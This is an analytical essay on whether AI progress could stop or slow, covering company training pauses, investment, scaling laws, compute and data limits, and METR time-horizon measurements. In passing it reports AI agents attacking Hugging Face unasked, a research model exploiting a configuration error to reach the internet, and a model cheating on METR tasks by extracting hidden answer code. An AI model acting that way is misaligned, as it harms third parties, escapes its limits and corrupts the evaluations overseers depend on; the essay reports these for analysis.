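Some of these causes are present now. Developers have again made very large promises and depend on the confidence of a fairly small number of funders. The worry that reasoning training won't carry over beyond mathematics and coding resembles Lighthill's complaint about toy problems. The clearest difference is that AI now has more paying customers, but this doesn't fully protect it, since expert systems had paying customers too.

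The AI winters are also weaker precedents for a standstill than their name implies, because progress declined much less than funding and attention did. Yann LeCun trained neural networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

### Stopping on purpose

Developers could also stop while their methods still worked, and in 2026 two of the leading companies briefly stopped parts of their work. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring, which continued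 after the pause, adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within seven weeks of the restart.

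By then, employees of frontier AI companies had publicly backed slowing down in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped it would gain perhaps an extra year or two before models became critically capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman also supported pacing and accepted that it would have a downside.

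Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic, too, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and security (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still unsatisfactory in January.

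Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint, but notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That disclosure makes a real delay likely, but doesn't show how much it slowed progress.

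The pauses have not visibly slowed the measured trend so far. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. OpenAI matched that score the same month despite its two training pauses. Anthropic's delay cannot have affected the trend, because it applies to a model that does not yet exist.

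A six-week loss of progress may never show up clearly. It would leave the time horizon about 13% shorter than it would otherwise have been if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 21% shorter if it doubles every four. The top of METR's May confidence interval was more than six times the bottom, so a loss of either size would be too small to detect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

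Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes a deliberate halt long enough to count as stagnation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, favour limits on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people, but call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

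AI progress would probably not stop until 2030 unless both the United States and China stopped developing it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The article argues that the United States could therefore slow down without losing its lead. But if American companies stopped altogether, these estimates suggest that the frontier would stop advancing for about a year, until Chinese developers passed it.

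### If the money ran out

AI progress could stall if investors stopped funding it, even if nobody set out to stop it. Leading companies spend far more on improving AI than on serving paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Only 27% of that, or about $2.4 billion, went on use that brought in revenue. The rest included spending on training, research and free users. A company in that position could cut most of its research and keep selling its existing models, which would closely match the stagnation scenario.

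AI companies' finances show signs of strain. Világgazdaság puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The giant cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of this, over two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025. In three months, the extra interest that lenders demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, on expected revenue of $35 billion. That shortfall would be about 80% larger than earlier forecasts.

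But investors were still putting money into AI in late 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News. That would pay for four and a half years of computing at the early-2026 rate of spending, but much less if spending keeps growing. Bogaart and colleagues found that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, by contrast, shortages of investment and good data have flattened progress by late 2026.

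Even a crash in investment would probably take time to stop progress at the frontier. Data centres that companies have already built would keep running, perhaps under new owners, and researchers could still look for better algorithms. Falling investment looks more likely to slow progress than to stop it, unless it also broke up the research teams or lasted many years.

### What a stop would leave behind

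If AI progress stopped now, the best systems would be well above the level of 2025 but still much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

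Businesses could do a good deal with such systems without further improvement in the models. They could give agents the tasks they do reliably, add checks on the others, and redesign jobs accordingly. In one ending of its Plateau scenario, the Centre for Future Generations describes doctors learning to cross-check AI recommendations, and scheduling assistants with fixed rules that prevent double-booking. Mollick based his ten-year estimate for this kind of work on the models of 2024.

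## What could slow progress without stopping it?

AI progress would slow if each gain needed more compute, money, data or research than the last, and developers couldn't increase these fast enough to compensate. Some of these pressures already exist, so people disagree mainly about how large they are and what offsets them.

### Diminishing returns

A scaling law usually takes the form of a power law. If C is training compute and L is a model's average error in predicting text, then

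L = E + kC⁻ᵃ.

E is the error that remains however large the model is, since no model can predict every next word from the words before it. The rest, kC⁻ᵃ, is the reducible error. Multiplying compute by m multiplies the reducible error by m⁻ᵃ, so it falls faster when a is larger.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, said on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That implies an exponent of about 0.05, so cutting the error to a fraction f of its present size takes (1/f)²⁰ times the compute. The table applies this to five equal cuts, assuming training compute grows fourfold a year.

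| Reducible error | Compute for this cut | Compute since the start | Years for this cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 90 | 8.2 times | 8.2 times | 1.5 |
| 90 to 80 | 10.5 times | 87 times | 1.7 |
| 80 to 70 | 14.4 times | 1,250 times | 1.9 |
| 70 to 60 | 21.8 times | 27,000 times | 2.2 |
| 60 to 50 | 38.3 times | 1.05 million times | 2.6 |

Each cut takes longer than the one before, as in the slow-gains scenario, even though compute grows exponentially throughout.

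But a smooth fall in error need not bring a smooth rise in useful ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that fails at 10% of steps will almost never finish. Halving its failure rate to 5% raises its chance of finishing to only 0.6%, but three more halvings raise it to 8%, 28% and then 53%. In real tasks, a mistake is less likely to ruin the result because a model can often notice and fix it. A fall in error can also bring no useful ability, for example if the model has only got better at predicting obscure names.

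The scaling law is therefore a good reason to expect rising costs, but it isn't enough to show that gains in usefulness will slow. Hobbs and colleagues point out that partial explanations of why scaling laws hold don't guarantee practical improvements from further scaling.

### Power, chips and data

Developers have overcome diminishing returns so far by using much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its 2024 paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether growth of about fourfold a year could last until 2030, and concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

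| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many American sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computation | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. The low estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of 10,000 times GPT-4, so any of the three could make the projection fail. But even the lowest figure in the table allows a training run 500 times as large as GPT-4's, so growth would slow rather than stop.

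To estimate the power needed, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

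The assumption about longer training looks doubtful. One speaker in Epoch AI's recorded discussion *AI in 2040* says runs may not get longer because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and because companies want to release products quickly. Without the threefold increase in length, the same run would need about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4–16 gigawatts.

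Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion and 16 gigawatts about $600 billion. Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. If a company waited for each site to open before starting one ten times as large, its compute could grow 3.2-fold a year with two-year builds, but only 1.8-fold with four-year builds.

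Data could also become scarce. Hobbs and colleagues report that the datasets used to train frontier models have grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, but Epoch expected the text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion words, to grow by only 50% in total by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable supply, and models can generate more data, but nobody knows how much of this will be as useful as human writing. The table gives a wide range for data because of this uncertainty.

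### What has happened to compute since

Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data and energy will probably continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. New capacity now doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

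The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they started with 25% and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about three years. Their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate by then, and probably sooner, because other companies will want chips too.

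We estimate that a shortage of this kind would delay a 2×10²⁹ FLOP training run by roughly two years. The largest training run known to Epoch is Grok 4's, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 2×10²⁹ would need 400 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that size in late 2029. At 2.5-fold growth, they would reach it around the start of 2032.

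Spending has held up so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In an August article listed on its newsletter page, Epoch concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

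Growth at individual sites is less steady. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in a round-up of its posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it predicted that no site would be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with growth returning to trend soon afterwards. Such a pause may slow progress for a year without changing the long-run rate, and it would be easy to mistake for a lasting slowdown.

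Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator while demand for its coding assistant surged.

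Running an AI agent depends on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, as well as on how fast they calculate. Manufacturers struggled to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2024, and Epoch AI listed this among the main limits on chip supply. By November 2026, however, the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, counting memory and the connections between chips, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. Forecasts based on raw compute alone may therefore overstate the computing shortage.

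### The end of cheap reasoning training

Reasoning training seemed to avoid these limits for a while because it started from a small base. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Josh You argued that tenfold growth every few months couldn't last much beyond a year. Once reasoning training used as much compute as the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year.

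Suppose reasoning training starts with a thousandth of total training compute. If it grows tenfold every four months while the total grows fourfold a year, it catches up in 15 months. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, may provide a better starting estimate. Its reasoning training took about 6×10²³ FLOP, while the largest runs at the time used more than 10²⁶, or about 170 times as much. Starting from that ratio, reasoning training would catch up in about 11 months.

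At least one company seems to have reached that point on schedule. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Other companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they have done the same.

The end of this catch-up has not visibly slowed AI's measured progress, since November's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above trend. This was a possibility that You had allowed for, noting that better data and algorithms might explain most of the gains.

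### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes the stronger argument that reasoning training gives poor returns as well as having less room to grow. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase raised its score from about 26% to 88%.

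Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that an improvement similar to one of these generational jumps would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

These returns were acceptable while reinforcement learning was cheap. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But if it already costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, making training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further scaling became too expensive.

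Developers would then depend mainly on giving models longer to think, which they pay for every time someone uses a model. Ord thinks the extra time doesn't make a model more intelligent. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" but little in 2026, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute his prediction. He also acknowledged that a new scaling idea could change it.

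Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges both parts of his argument. On cost, it estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5–10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

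Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI has given falls of between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance, while a September 2026 article in its newsletter put the fall at 13 times. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found rapid falls, but noted that much progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models. These findings are compatible because an ability can become cheap soon after it appears, even if each new ability is expensive at first. Lower prices spread existing abilities quickly, but they counter Ord's argument about the frontier only if they also make the next advance affordable.

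Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more directly whether rising spending per task explains the recent gains by recalculating time horizons with limits on cost. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest limits, which is good evidence that spending isn't the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because models may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more economical than they are.

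Epoch AI objected that Ord's figure of 10,000 for training comes from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers. In another study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. His exact figure is therefore too uncertain to support a forecast, but the cheapest increases in reinforcement learning can still happen only once.

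If training compute grows more slowly, developers can make up some of the loss by giving models longer to think, but this takes much more inference compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same result. Models with more training also do better at every inference budget.

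### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute, unless those also become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, is the best-known argument that new ideas take increasing effort. It estimates that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, so harder ideas slow progress only when research effort fails to keep up.

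As a rough illustration, an 18-fold increase in research effort over about 21 doublings in chip density means each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. If algorithms follow the same pattern and become three times as efficient each year, research effort would have to grow by about 24% a year to sustain that rate. AI companies have increased their research spending much faster than this. But algorithms may run out of easy improvements sooner than chips did, and much of the effort goes into experiments that need scarce compute.

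The threefold rate corresponds to the older estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Some later estimates are far higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a 60-fold annual gain. Its author acknowledges in the comments that the data leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, and expects the true figure to be higher as a result.

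"Catch-up" progress measures how quickly later models match an existing ability with less compute. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier. For example, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, but this doesn't help them build the first model with a new ability. A 60-fold gain in catch-up efficiency is therefore weak evidence that frontier progress is that fast.

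New ideas still matter at the frontier, and reasoning training is a recent example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics without much more training compute. Progress may depend on occasional discoveries of this size, and averages over many years hide that dependence.

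If investment in AI stopped growing as a share of the economy, ordinary improvements in algorithms and hardware would still keep AI advancing for some time. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates that, in that case, algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware improving 1.4-fold would together provide about ten times as much effective compute every 1.6 years, which is a 4.2-fold gain each year. If training compute instead kept growing fourfold a year, threefold better algorithms would raise effective compute 12-fold a year. Each gain that depends on effective compute would therefore take about 70% longer without the growth in investment. Two steps of the OECD's 30% rule would lengthen it by a similar amount, but this slowdown would happen once rather than at every doubling.

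### Work that is hard to check

AI progress could also slow in most kinds of work while staying fast in a few. Reasoning training works well when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. A computer can't check a business strategy in the same way, and the strategy's results may take years to appear.

Josh You points out that developers may also run short of the many difficult, varied and easily marked problems they need. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as learning to predict text does. He therefore thinks that recent benchmarks, which cover mostly checkable work, are a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than benchmarks were before reasoning models.

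There is some evidence that reasoning training carries over to other kinds of tasks. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that scores on different benchmarks correlate well, even across subjects. But most benchmarks use tasks with answers that someone can mark reliably, so they can't show whether ability extends to other work. Larger models also tend to do better at everything, which would produce a correlation even if reasoning training carried over poorly.

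Mathematicians' use of AI is better evidence because it goes beyond exam questions. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. But mathematics is the easiest case, because its results are unusually easy to check. The leading model can differ even between mathematics and programming, which both suit reasoning training. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index.

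Models that score well on benchmarks can still fall short at ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index. A single test can't show whether this gap between benchmarks and useful work is closing.

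If reasoning training doesn't carry over to new fields by itself, developers can still extend it one field at a time. Epoch says much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying it beyond mathematics and coding. For each new field, developers would have to collect realistic tasks and find a reliable way to mark the results, perhaps by paying specialists. Progress in law or management might then depend more on how quickly people can write and mark good exercises than on how quickly companies can build data centres.

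## Is progress exponential, and could it stay so without AGI?

AI progress is exponential on some measures and linear on others, even when the measures rank the models in much the same order. The length of software tasks that the best models can complete, known as their time horizon, has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024. People who ask whether progress is exponential are usually asking about the time horizon.

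### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person, so it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, gives the example of a payment system that has to match transactions across currencies and time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

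An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts automatically, and reviewers check any that look like cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success, p, for a task of any length:

p = 1/(1 + (L/H)ᵇ).

L is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the model's chance of success, p, is 1/2. At the 80% horizon, (L/H)ᵇ equals 1/4, so L = H/4^(1/b).

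METR estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a quarter as long, which makes b about 1. On this curve, the model would have a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one.

Time horizons are averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

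### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for most of the models below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last figure comes from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
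| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR's estimate of May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's doubling time was about six months from GPT-4 to o1, just under four months from o1 to GPT-5, and three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the whole 35 months, it averaged 4.7 months. The Government Office for Science's figures give a faster rate, one doubling every three months, because the office dated the 4-minute horizon to March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release.

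METR's own doubling times also depend on the period:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, in METR's table of January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, in the same table | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 8-fold |

The 89-day figure is the least certain because it relies on the fewest models, and METR found that the trend was sensitive to its mix of tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so spread over two years, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

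The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. It also measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, where the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend. The cybersecurity results are weak independent confirmation, because METR's suite already includes such tasks and because they, like programming tasks, are easy to check.

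METR's November update was meant to keep up with the models. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement.

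### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upwards

Epoch AI calculates the ECI by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that the gap between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark. This lets it compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, eight points above GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken nearly seven months, but it took about two. One jump between two models isn't enough to establish a new trend.

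The linear trend on the ECI is consistent with the exponential trend on METR's chart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the later readings.

Suppose the first model has an index score of 150 and a time horizon of one hour, and its successors follow this rule. The last column shows results on an invented benchmark, where a model with an index score of 165 solves half the problems.

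| Year | Index score | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 1 | 165 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 180 | 64 hours | 95% |
| 3 | 195 | 512 hours | 99.8% |

Progress across the same models would look steady on the index and explosive on the time horizon, but on the benchmark it would seem to stall in the third year.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of the columns shows the true rate of progress, because no scale of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If only the ranking of models is reliable, we can stretch or squeeze the scale to turn a line into an exponential or a plateau, and we cannot determine from the data which version is right.

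OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has the same problem. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published the improvement in its models' perplexity and proposed using it to pace AI development. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. It is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so when one falls in a straight line, the other falls along a curve.

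Lewis's objection defeats the claim that "AI capability" as such is growing exponentially. It is weaker against claims about a specific quantity, such as the length of the tasks models can complete. An employer who wants to hand over a 40-hour programming task can ask when models will manage that length without deciding whether the step from 20 to 40 hours equals the step from one to two.

### Signs that progress has sped up

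The best current evidence that growth is becoming faster than exponential comes from one company, Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of three models better than any the public has seen. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times as high after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

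METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This figure matters because a speed-up that comes from AI could lead to further speed-ups, whereas one that comes from spending lasts only while spending accelerates. Outsiders cannot check the figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

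There are other possible explanations. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look like an acceleration. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that the public models alone show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

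The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, since even the bottom of METR's range is above 1. But the evidence covers one company and about a year, so it is too early to say whether progress across the whole frontier is now on a faster exponential or is no longer exponential.

### How far can we extend the line?

Many technologies grow along an S-curve, which starts out looking exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. For the standard (logistic) version, there is a simple way to see how well the early part hides the ceiling. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would have produced and K is the ceiling, the actual value H satisfies

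1/H = 1/E + 1/K.

Rearranging gives 1 − H/E = H/K, so the horizon falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If time horizons will level off at 160 hours, a horizon of 16 hours is 10% of the ceiling and only 10% below the exponential. Even with a ceiling of 32 hours, a 16-hour horizon would be one doubling below the exponential, and METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, is too wide to detect a gap of that size.

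METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate a particular ceiling, but they are at most evidence against one within a few doublings of today's models.

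The data are weakest for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of those 31. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings. David Rein of METR, whom Timothy Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

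Modelling choices matter less than this. METR (2026) estimated that capping tasks at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10–15%, and that better modelling might raise the 80% horizon by around 20%. More complex statistical models seemed fairly unlikely to give results outside the existing margins of error.

Cheating can affect estimates far more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. That gap is over four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate, which makes the result too uncertain to infer a trend from. The problem may get worse, because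 more capable models are better at finding flaws in tests.

Critics' more basic complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. He notes that METR's researchers had themselves listed several differences from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few.

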